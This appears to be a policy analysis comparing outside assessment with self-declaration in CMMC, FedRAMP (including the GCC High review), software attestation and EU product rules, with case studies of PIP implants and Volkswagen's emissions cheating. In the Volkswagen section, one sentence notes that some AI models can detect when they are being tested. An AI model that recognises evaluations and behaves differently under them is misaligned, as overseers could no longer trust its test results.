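The Cyber AB, the only accreditation body for CMMC, sent the Pentagon a written defence of outside assessment in August 2026. It has a large interest in the outcome. Its contract with the Pentagon pays it nothing, and according to the DoD Inspector General, firms must pay an application fee and an activation fee to become assessors. Fewer firms would pay these fees if no contractor had to hire an assessor. The Cyber AB also warned that its network of assessors might not survive another long interruption.

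The Cyber AB's central argument is that the Pentagon must rely on third-party certification because neither self-assessment nor government inspection is workable. It argues that self-assessment has failed, even with the threat of fraud suits, and that the government cannot hire enough inspectors for the whole industry.

The argument leaves out combinations of the three. The government could accept self-assessments and re-inspect a small share of them. Inspecting 2% of 100,000 companies a year would take 2,000 inspections, about as many as private assessors have completed since early 2025. However, a 2% chance of exposure deters lying only if the penalty is about 50 times what the company gains by it, and many small contractors could not pay that much. Random re-inspection at this rate would let the Pentagon estimate the scores' accuracy but would probably not deter enough lying to make them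 accurate.

The Cyber AB's most useful evidence is its admission that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" of the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. The Cyber AB blamed a conflict of interest inside every company. The staff who run the computers also have to report on how secure they are, and their managers may read any gap as a sign of poor work. The senior official who signs the affirmation may therefore be sincere but badly informed.

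This admission supports the Cyber AB's own case, so it is not entirely disinterested. But few organisations could have known the requirements better or had stronger reasons to get their own scores right. If the Cyber AB still scored itself too generously, an ordinary machine shop with one part-time computer technician is likely to do the same. Government staff gave the Cyber AB its official result, so the remedy need not be a private assessor. A company could also get some of the benefit from a separate internal team that does not report to the head of computing.

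The Cyber AB also concedes that certification can discourage companies from improving their security. A contractor that makes a significant change to a certified network has to pay for another complete assessment, even if its certificate has years left, so it may put off replacing an old system. The Cyber AB suggests that assessors examine only what has changed. It would also allow smaller assessment teams, replace a slow government background check with a commercial one, and give companies credit for other accredited certificates they hold. It admits that these changes would not drastically cut costs, because most of the expense comes from the 110 requirements.

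### What the task force has proposed

The Pentagon gave a reform task force 60 days to review the whole programme. It also asked the industry for advice, including on how to make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

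When the suspension began, Davies had not ruled out cancelling CMMC altogether. On 9 September, just before the 60 days ran out, officials were still reading more than 1,100 responses totalling over 10,000 pages, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

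Davies's remarks in September, which included a complaint about the programme's scope, give a better idea of the direction. CMMC protects data, but none of its 110 requirements covers the machines on a contractor's production line. An attacker could therefore halt the manufacture of missile parts at a company with a perfect score, and more outside assessors would not prevent this. The Cyber AB agrees that the requirements should cover such equipment where it is relevant. It also wants hired attackers to test contractors' defences, if the government makes this affordable.

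Contractors also complained that Pentagon offices label controlled information inconsistently. A contractor that cannot tell which files are controlled cannot reliably decide which of its systems belong in the assessment, and any mistake carries over into the assessor's work.

Like Davies, the Cyber AB wants to depend less on occasional checks. It proposes software that scans for outdated systems, missing updates and signs of intrusion between assessments. This could catch declines in security that a visit every three years would miss. How far the Pentagon could trust the results would depend on who controls the data. If contractors collect the readings and decide what to send, continuous monitoring is just more frequent self-attestation. If their security providers report directly to the Pentagon, as Danish employers and banks do to the tax authority, contractors would have less to misreport.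 But the providers would still work for the contractors and could lose a customer by reporting too many problems.

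## FedRAMP: cloud services examined by assessors they hire

Many defence contractors keep sensitive files in a commercial cloud, on computers that a company such as Microsoft runs and rents out over the internet. The Pentagon requires these clouds to meet the standards of FedRAMP, the federal approval programme set up in 2011. Unlike CMMC, FedRAMP has relied on private assessors for more than a decade.

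### How a cloud service gains approval

The provider first writes a system security plan, which describes the service and explains how it meets each security requirement. It then hires an accredited assessor to test the service. Under the traditional process described in GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), an agency that wants the service can sponsor the provider, review the evidence and formally accept any remaining risk. FedRAMP's office then reviews the documents and lists the service in a public catalogue.

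Other agencies can reuse the package, though each must decide for itself whether to accept the risk. Reuse saves a lot of duplicated work, but if the assessor misses a flaw, every agency that relies on the package inherits the mistake.

Continuous monitoring begins after approval. The provider regularly sends security reports, such as the results of scans for known flaws, to its government customers, which are supposed to read them and act on them. An assessor also returns periodically.

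An assessor can establish some facts independently but must rely on the provider for others. It can check whether a login works without a second proof of identity. It can also test the encryption on a connection it knows about, but it needs the provider's diagrams to know which connections exist. It can confirm that an account belongs to someone with a security clearance, but not whose instructions that person is following. The provider also supplies the scan results, and agencies, unlike the Danish tax authority, have no outside figures to compare them with.

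### What official reviews found

In 2019 GAO checked approval documents at four agencies, including the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP. At three of them, including GSA, security plans lacked some required information and assessment reports only partly summarised the test results. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reports that FedRAMP approved many packages with missing details before it began examining new ones more strictly. An agency that reuses an incomplete package cannot fully assess the risk it is accepting, though missing paperwork doesn't prove that the service is insecure.

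For its 2024 report, GAO questioned six agencies and 13 providers. It chose eight of the providers at random from recently approved services and the other five because agencies used them most, so it heard little from companies that had given up on approval. Providers complained that assessors were inconsistent, and agencies complained that providers submitted incomplete documents. Estimates of the cost of an approval ran from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because nobody had told agencies and providers which costs to count. Most estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000, according to Nextgov's *GSA, OMB lag on FedRAMP improvements, GAO finds* (2024).

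Approval was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) admitted that in late 2024 it took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. By then the programme had approved just over 350 services in 13 years, or about 27 a year. By June 2025, according to FedRAMP (2025), the time from submission to approval had fallen to 30 days or less. In late November 2026 FedRAMP listed 557 services, about 200 more than two years earlier.

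ProPublica reports that over the same period, FedRAMP's staff shrank to roughly two dozen and its annual budget to $10m, the lowest in a decade. FedRAMP could be approving services faster with fewer people because its methods are better or because its reviews are shallower.

Agencies often neglect the monitoring that should follow approval. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the provider's reports for one of its systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs produced no evidence that it had collected or reviewed activity logs for either of its two systems. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, and some agencies may have done more monitoring than they could prove.

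Other auditors have found similar problems. *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (2026), by CIGIE, a council of inspectors general, drew on 35 audit reports from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 12 had findings on agencies' oversight of providers, 10 on continuous monitoring and 13 on assessment and authorisation. The audited agencies were not chosen to be representative, so these counts are not failure rates for agencies as a whole. Some of the gaps were basic. In 2024, for example, the Interior Department's inspector general found that the department had no complete inventory of its cloud systems.

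Providers sometimes neglect their responsibilities too. In 2025 FedRAMP sent them messages about an emergency directive from the federal cybersecurity agency. According to FedRAMP (2026), the messages systematically failed to arrive because providers had not maintained their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now sends test messages.

### Five years of questions about GCC High

The best-documented case is the FedRAMP review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's email and office software for sensitive government information. ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

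The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, after a private assessor and the department's staff had examined it. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the service encrypts it. Microsoft objected that drawing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where the service encrypted and decrypted data. Members of the FedRAMP team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this detail.

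A former reviewer said Microsoft's assessors had the same trouble. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence anything they would not tell a client or put in an official report. In 2020 Coalfire and Kratos, which Microsoft had hired one after the other, both reportedly admitted that getting enough information for a proper assessment was "difficult to impossible". Kratos still recommended the product. The firm denies that it would approve anything it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed.

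In October 2023 FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again if it still wanted approval. By then FedRAMP's staff had held 18 technical sessions with the company and spent 480 hours on the package, about 12 weeks' work for one person. That work was spread over more than three years, while much of the government was adopting the product.

Microsoft and the Justice Department objected at a meeting that December. Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of an assessor that FedRAMP had approved. This is a reasonable complaint about duplicated work, but FedRAMP's approval only shows that an assessor is generally competent. The dispute was about whether anyone had seen enough of this product. The Justice Department's chief information officer, who had originally decided to use GCC High, sided with Microsoft. Microsoft hired her in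 2025 and says the hiring was not connected to her decisions.

A new FedRAMP team tried again in 2024 to review GCC High, but finished reviewing only two of its many services. The team found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

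The team's summary explains that refusing would have affected the agencies that already used GCC High. FedRAMP let agencies deploy a product while its review was under way, so refusal became more disruptive the longer the review lasted, which left a provider little reason to hurry.

Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions. It also says that it never received the 2024 team's criticisms. Its representative conceded that the company may have been "incompetent in how we drew drawings", but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template. The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether GCC High sent data unencrypted, and none of this establishes that it did.

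### Engineers in China

For about a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department barred foreigners from accessing its most sensitive unclassified data, so Microsoft arranged for Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to work on the engineers' behalf. ProPublica described the procedure in July 2025. An engineer in China would file a request to do a job, and an escort would pick it up and join the engineer on a video call. The engineer then sent commands for the escort to enter into the government's system.

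The escorts often could not understand the commands. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a security clearance but no particular technical skills. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. ProPublica reports no attack carried out this way, though one might be hard to detect.

In February 2025, Microsoft sent the department's IT agency a 125-page security plan, a copy of which ProPublica obtained. Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. It did not mention that these people included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company. The IT agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

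Microsoft says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreign. It said its work determines whether a company has documented its security controls accurately. The escort process could pass that test, because a screened American sat between the engineer and the system.

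Microsoft says that it disclosed the arrangement and that the government approved it. It also says that it monitored the sessions closely and that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data. After the first report, it stopped using engineers in China for the department's systems. ProPublica then found that Microsoft had also used engineers in China for a less restricted government cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The Pentagon later banned the practice (Nextgov, *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, 2025).

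### Sorting the failures

From the government's side, the use of engineers in China looks like a scope gap. Officials and assessors examined whether unscreened staff had escorts, and apparently did not ask where those staff were. Whether it was also concealment depends on Microsoft's intent, which the evidence does not establish. A former Microsoft manager told ProPublica that Defense Department officials had raised concerns about the company's global workforce when it was first seeking their business. Microsoft therefore knew the subject mattered to the department, but it had also discussed the subject with some officials there. The sentence in the plan was true but incomplete, so fraud would be harder to prove than if Microsoft had invented a score.

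A weak standard also contributed. Federal guidance for maintenance on government premises recommended that escorts be technically qualified. Checking that an escort is present is much easier than checking that the escort can recognise a malicious command, but only the second check protects the data.

The dispute over GCC High's diagrams began as a problem of access, which can stop even an honest and competent assessor from doing the job. If the former reviewer's account is right, it then became a problem of capture, because the assessors shared their doubts with FedRAMP privately while agencies deciding whether to buy the product read a favourable report. The confidential channel gave FedRAMP information it might otherwise have missed, but it also let assessors avoid confronting their client.

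FedRAMP's reviewers did not depend on Microsoft for fees, and they found the problem. They still approved the product because the government already relied on it. A more thorough assessment would not have changed the decision, but a rule against wide deployment before approval might have.

### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025, GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification", to distinguish it from an agency's own decision to use a service. It has also replaced its three security levels with four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels.

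The older process, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the federal catalogue of security controls, relies mainly on reviewing paperwork at one point in time. The table compares it with 20x.

| | Traditional Rev5 | 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Written security plan and supporting documents | Machine-readable results for a set of security outcomes |
| Timing | Assessments at fixed points, with regular reports in between | Repeated automated checks, plus a yearly assessment |
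| Sponsor | Usually an agency | None needed |
| Assessor's findings | Separate assessment report | Summaries that the provider includes in its package |
| Who hires the assessor | Provider | Provider |

Under 20x, a provider could have software inspect every administrator's account each day and publish whether each one requires a second proof of identity, instead of describing its policy in a document. This should be very good at catching settings that drift from the policy. If a setting goes wrong on a random day, it stays wrong for an average of six months with a yearly assessment, but only about 12 hours with a daily check.

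But software tests only what someone has programmed it to test. A check of administrators' accounts would have passed Microsoft's escorts, who were cleared Americans using their own accounts, and would not have detected the engineers telling them what to type. The provider also controls the data, as with the monitoring proposed for CMMC, so it could leave a troublesome system out of the check.

Assessors therefore still have much to check. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), they must confirm that the provider's security measures match its documents. They must also inspect the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and cannot rely on screenshots alone. FedRAMP expects them to observe live processes and question the provider's engineers. It also expects them to examine the systems that generate the automated results, because a faulty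 check could report success every day for years.

The assessor gives its summary, including any failures and disputes, to the provider, which puts it in the package for agencies to read. The assessor must make sure that the provider has not changed its meaning. FedRAMP lets assessors advise providers on improving their security because it holds that collaboration does not weaken independence. But an assessor who has recommended a fix may be reluctant to report that it doesn't work. CMMC is stricter and bars people from assessing a company they recently helped to prepare.

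The new rules also require providers to give assessors evidence that their measures are in place, which should make a dispute like the one over GCC High easier to resolve. They don't remove the pressure to approve a product that agencies already rely on.

There is a larger disagreement about what FedRAMP is for. A 2024 White House memorandum called for an expert programme to analyse and validate providers' claims. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. GAO's 2026 review found that some agencies could not show they were reading the information they already had. In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) also barred agencies from imposing extra security requirements on a certified service unless senior officials found a demonstrable need. Common requirements spare providers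 from having to meet a different set for each of dozens of customers, but they leave each agency responsible for a risk it has limited power to reduce.

FedRAMP opened 20x for general use in June 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), after pilots with a few dozen services at most. By late November, 37 of the 557 listed services, or about 7%, had 20x certification. FedRAMP announced the first full certification at Class C on 2 November and was still consulting on a pilot for Class D. There has been little time to learn whether the automated evidence is accurate.

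The new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications in June 2027. FedRAMP says existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028, so most approved services may depend on the older kind of evidence for some time. New providers can also enter at Class A with an existing SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial audit of how a company's controls worked over several months. FedRAMP (2026) gives them 12 months from their first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class.

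### The self-attestation form for secure software

The government took a much lighter approach to the software that agencies buy. After Russian hackers broke into federal agencies in 2020 through software from SolarWinds, the White House told agencies to get a signed statement from each supplier saying that it followed secure development practices. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a standard form for this in March 2024.

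The form asked the supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, to attest to four things, and a knowingly false answer could be a crime. The first was that the company built its software in a secure environment, with measures such as multi-factor authentication and activity logs. The second was that it made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy. The third was that it kept records, as far as feasible, of where its own code and outside components came from. The fourth was that it checked for security flaws before each release and had a policy for fixing them.

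A supplier could submit an assessment by a FedRAMP-approved assessor instead of attesting for itself, but it had little reason to pay for one when its own signature was enough. The form was also easier to sign honestly than a CMMC score, because phrases such as "good-faith effort" leave a lot of room for judgement. That would also make it harder to prove that an answer was false.

In January 2025 President Biden ordered suppliers to send CISA supporting evidence and told the agency to validate a sample of the attestations. Re-inspecting a sample could have measured how often suppliers were wrong. President Trump cancelled those provisions in June 2025, before they produced any results. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the attestation requirement itself, calling the process unproven and burdensome. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance to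 demand from its suppliers.

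## European product rules: manufacturers' declarations and notified bodies

The European Union has relied on manufacturers' own declarations since the 1980s. A company must put the letters CE on a toaster, a toy or a pacemaker before selling it in the EU. The mark is the manufacturer's statement that the product meets all the EU laws that require the mark.

The manufacturer, not an authority, puts the CE mark on a product. It first works out which laws apply, compiles a technical file of designs, risk analyses and test results, and signs a declaration of conformity. For riskier products, a private assessor called a notified body must also examine the design, the factory or the product before the manufacturer signs. Shoppers see the same mark in both cases, except for a four-digit number beside it that identifies the notified body if one took part in controlling production.

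### How the law decides who checks

EU product laws set broad requirements, for example that a toaster must not give its user an electric shock. Private European standards organisations write standards that supply the technical details, such as how hot a handle may get and how to measure it. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the EU has published a reference to it. Manufacturers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but if they do, the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

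Each law also lists the assessment procedures, called modules, that a manufacturer may use. The European Commission's official handbook, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), describes the full set, which the table simplifies.

| Module | What the notified body does |
|---|---|
| A | Usually nothing: the manufacturer assesses its own design and production |
| B, combined with C, D, E or F | Examines the design or a specimen; in most combinations it also checks production |
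| G | Examines each individual product |
| H | Approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system for design and production |

ProductIP's *Product Compliance Resources* explains that Module A is the only procedure that does not require a notified body. It covers most household electrical goods. A toy maker can also use it if harmonised standards cover all the toy's hazards; otherwise, a notified body must examine the design. Gas cookers and the riskiest medical implants always need a notified body.

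Each EU country designates and supervises its own notified bodies, and notifies the European Commission and the other member states of those it has designated. A manufacturer can hire a suitable notified body in any EU country, and the certificate is valid in all of them. Manufacturers can therefore look across the EU for a lenient assessor, and one country's poor supervision can put people at risk in the others.

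After products go on sale, national officials carry out what EU law calls market surveillance. They can demand the technical file, buy samples without identifying themselves, and order a company to withdraw or recall a product. Under module A, this is usually the first time anyone outside the company's control has checked its declaration.

### Failure rates among products on sale

Market surveillance produces test results for products whose makers have already declared them compliant, which the evidence on defence contractors lacks. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that authorities in 13 countries sent barbecues, camping cookers and gas stoves to an independent laboratory. Authorities in 13 countries also tested cheap electronic gadgets for hazardous substances, according to Mediaconnect's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*.

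Britain inherited many of its product rules from the EU. Its regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), tested a basket of consumer goods in 2021 and 2022, half from shops and half from websites, and published the results in *Product safety baseline compliance research*. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, tested electrical goods in 2022. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), the council took them from shop shelves in seven EU countries and chose only products with no sign of third-party assessment.

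| Products | Tester | Number tested | Failed | What the failures include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas appliances | EU authorities | 74 | 73% | Missing paperwork or markings (31%), poor performance (42%) |
| Electronic gadgets | EU authorities | 173 | 50% | Restricted substances, mostly plasticisers in cables and plugs |
| Consumer goods | OPSS | 700 | 49% | Anything from a wrong label to a hazard |
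| Self-declared electrical goods | TIC Council | 120 | 71% | Dangerous faults (23%) |

A product can fail without being dangerous. Officials had finished assessing the risk of 48 of the 54 gas appliances that failed, and rated 38 as low risk or no risk and ten as medium, high or serious risk. Missing paperwork still matters, because without it officials may be unable to trace the manufacturer or find out what it tested.

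The gas appliances had the highest failure rate in the table, even though EU law requires a notified body to assess mass-produced gas appliances. Some manufacturers may have skipped that step. Others may have sent a notified body a better product than the one they sold, or let quality slip afterwards. The Commission's article does not separate these cases, so the results don't measure how well notified bodies work, but they do show that requiring an outside assessment is not enough to keep bad products off the market.

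Where people shop may matter too. Among the electronic gadgets, 71% of those bought online failed, compared with 36% of those bought in shops. In Britain, 52% of online purchases and 45% of shop purchases failed, a much smaller gap that could be due to chance.

### The testing industry's comparison

To show that certification makes products safer, a study would have to compare similar certified and uncertified products. The best-known attempt comes from IFIA, a testing-industry trade association that later became part of the TIC Council. In a letter to NIST, it reported that among small household appliances tested between 2014 and 2016, 17% of self-declared products had faults serious enough to cause a high risk of fire or permanent injury, compared with under 1% of certified ones (IFIA, 2018).

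The self-declared products came mostly from Europe and the certified ones mostly from the United States. The two markets differ in mains voltage, brands and how readily injured customers sue, so certification may explain only part of the gap. IFIA's letter does not give the number of products tested. A better study would compare similar products with and without a voluntary certification mark, bought from the same European shops. Even then, careful manufacturers would probably be more likely to pay for the mark.

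IFIA wrote to persuade NIST not to favour self-declaration, and its members sell the alternative, independent verification. The TIC Council's later survey has the same conflict of interest. It used an outside laboratory, which reduces the scope for bias in the tests but not in the choice of products. Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) was written by a certification manager who personally bought 20 of the 120 products in Stockholm. Nemko describes the selection as random, but someone who certifies heaters professionally can probably guess which ones will fail.

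Intertek also reports that the share of dangerous products rose from 17% in 2017 to 23%. The 23% is based on only 120 products, so it has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and the rise could be due to chance. The increase in the overall failure rate, from 56% to 71%, is stronger evidence of a real change, provided that the two surveys covered similar goods.

IFIA admits in its letter, against its members' interests, that a laboratory that tests only what a manufacturer sends cannot tell whether it has received a "golden sample", made with more care than the products on sale. Full certification reduces this problem by adding factory visits and further tests.

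The letter also shows who pays under each system. The US workplace safety agency estimated in 2008 that relying on manufacturers' declarations would cost it $360m a year, mainly for surveillance it would have to do itself. Its existing system of third-party certification cost it about $1m. Much of that difference is not a saving to society, because manufacturers pay the certifiers and can pass the cost on to customers.

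### Looking where the problems are

Sponsors with nothing to sell can also produce misleading failure rates if they target suspicious products. For one programme, OPSS chose cheap, unbranded goods from online marketplaces, including some rated below three stars. OPSS warns in *OMP product testing programme* that the results therefore do not represent everything the marketplaces sell.

Suppose 10% of all heaters are dangerous, but the rate is 40% among the most suspicious-looking fifth and 2.5% among the rest. Inspectors who buy only from the suspicious fifth will remove more dangerous heaters for their money than inspectors who buy at random. But anyone who takes 40% as the rate for the whole market will overstate the danger fourfold.

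Some sponsors conflate finding hazards with measuring the rate of non-compliance. LightingEurope's *Results online mystery shopper exercise 2024* (2025) set out to establish the rate of non-compliant lighting on online marketplaces, but used a risk-based approach, so it cannot establish that rate, though it may have found real hazards. LightingEurope represents lighting manufacturers, who lose sales to cheap imports if the marketplaces do not remove them.

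The OPSS basket is probably the most neutral of these measures, because the regulator wanted a baseline and does not sell certification. It suggests that declarations of full compliance are wrong about half the time for goods like those in the basket, though the faults are often harmless.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland approved

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants under the supervision of a notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It also approved the design of PIP's silicone implants in 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class. The design specified a medical gel made by the American company NuSil, but PIP had been filling many of its implants with an unapproved industrial gel since late 2002.

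French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. Health authorities in several countries advised them to have the implants removed. A French court convicted PIP's managers of fraud and aggravated deception.

TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system and audit it periodically. The law also allowed, but did not require, TÜV to make unannounced visits and test products. According to a French commercial court, TÜV told PIP in advance when it would visit and never took an implant from the production line to analyse its contents. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports TÜV's position that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and not the implants.

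The purchasing records could have exposed the fraud. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, though it made about 20,000 implants that year that should have contained it. TÜV's auditors inspected the purchasing department that November. Certifiers later told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

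TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it looks, because an auditor would have had to separate the orders for one gel from those for many other materials, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that it had no reason to be suspicious, because until late 2009 PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other companies'.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide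 when patients can claim damages from them.

Under this rule, the evidence that would trigger a closer look may be in records that the notified body has no duty to open. The Cour de cassation partly closed this gap in 2023. TÜV's auditors had admitted inspecting the purchasing department, so the court treated the mismatch between gel and implants as an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. But it overturned part of the judgment against TÜV, because the lower court had blamed TÜV for CE marks going back to April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it.

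Courts disagreed for years about what TÜV owed to patients. van Leeuwen (2017), in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*, attributes this to the difficulty of combining rules for putting products on the market with liability for defective ones. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that a French appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015 and that another judgment in 2021 ordered it to pay each plaintiff €3,000.

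PIP concealed its fraud, and TÜV looked mostly at what PIP chose to show it. The best check would have used an outside record, as the Danish tax authority does with salaries. PIP could have forged its own invoices, but its gel supplier, NuSil, had no obvious reason to lie about how much it had sold.

### A fictitious hip implant

In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, tested notified bodies in several countries. They invented a Chinese company and a metal hip implant, and wrote a technical file for the implant. The design closely resembled a real implant that the manufacturer DePuy had recalled in 2010 because it wore out early and released metal into patients' bodies. A Czech notified body was prepared to approve the invented implant, and a representative of one notified body told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers,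 not patients.

The test resembles the proposal to plant known faults and count how many an assessor reports. Unlike PIP, the reporters had not hidden the problem, so concealment can't explain why an assessor was willing to approve the design. The staff may have missed the danger, or they may have seen it and wanted the fee. The reporters contacted too few notified bodies to estimate how common such leniency was, and they stopped before obtaining a certificate. But a manufacturer needs only one willing notified body to sell a bad implant throughout the EU.

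The EU also changed who supervises the notified bodies. Each national authority had worked alone on its audits and had some reason to go easy on a local business that earned fees from abroad. From 2013, officials from the Commission and other member states joined these audits. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to under 60 within a few years, as some lost their status and others gave it up. This suggests the joint audits were stricter, though it does not show how well the remaining bodies did their work.

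### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Better assessors would have solved the problem with the hip implant, but Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests that the testers had carried out correctly.

In Europe, a national authority approved each car model after a laboratory test. The carmaker usually paid a private technical service to run or witness the test. In the United States, carmakers tested their own models and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some of the tests. In both places, the car stood on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds while instruments analysed its exhaust.

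Volkswagen's software monitored the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During an emissions test the wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers, so the software could detect the test and run the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and according to the EPA the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars.

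The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, exposed the gap without looking for fraud. It wanted to know how diesel cars that polluted heavily on European roads could meet stricter American limits. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another five to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's result made it harder to argue that the road test was too demanding. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests by California's regulator.

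After the engineers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. American regulators then refused to approve the next year's diesel models, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

A more independent laboratory running the same test would have got the same false result. The engineers succeeded because they tested the cars in conditions that the software did not detect as a test. This matters for AI too, since some models can detect when someone is testing them.

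European officials had already seen part of the evidence in 2011, when the Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. But a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no European authority had searched for cheating software before the American case. Officials could explain the gap between road and laboratory results innocently, because the old laboratory test was so gentle that a car without cheating software could pass it and still pollute heavily on a motorway. Exhaust measurements alone could not show whether the cause was a weak test or software that detected the test. To find out, someone had to examine the software or vary the test enough to expose any cheating.

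Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test as well. Since 2020, the Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. A carmaker could still design around the road test's limits on temperature, speed and altitude, but the test is much harder for software to recognise than a fixed laboratory routine.

### Stricter medical device rules and too few notified bodies

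The EU first responded to PIP in 2013, when the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, test samples, and check that the quantity of important raw materials matched the number of finished products. A recommendation is not binding, so the EU wrote a new medical device regulation, which it adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021.

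Under the regulation, notified bodies must audit a manufacturer's quality system at least once a year. They must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples from production or the market. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so this minimum would have guaranteed only one unannounced visit during that time. But PIP could not have predicted the date, so it would have had to keep its bad gel hidden all the time.

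The regulation also made notified bodies reapply for their status under stricter rules, and joint teams had to assess them before they could begin. This reduced the number of notified bodies, while the reform increased the work each had to do. Only about 20 had qualified by May 2021, with more than 20,000 old certificates to replace. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications and received about 2,000 certificates.

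Hospitals risked losing devices they relied on, some of which had no close substitute. In 2023 the EU therefore gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 to replace the certificates of the highest-risk devices, and until the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, a manufacturer must have applied for a new certificate and met other conditions. Even so, some devices may still be on sale more than ten years after the regulation's adoption based on an assessment under the old rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly by ending the five-year limit on new certificates.

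The Pentagon, facing its own shortage of assessors, suspended outside assessment for most contractors. The EU kept the requirement and postponed the deadline, which meant years of delay but gave notified bodies a reason to keep hiring and training staff.

### High-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies the CE mark to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Others are safety components of products that already need outside assessment, such as some lifts and toys. The act's separate duties for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, do not involve the CE mark.

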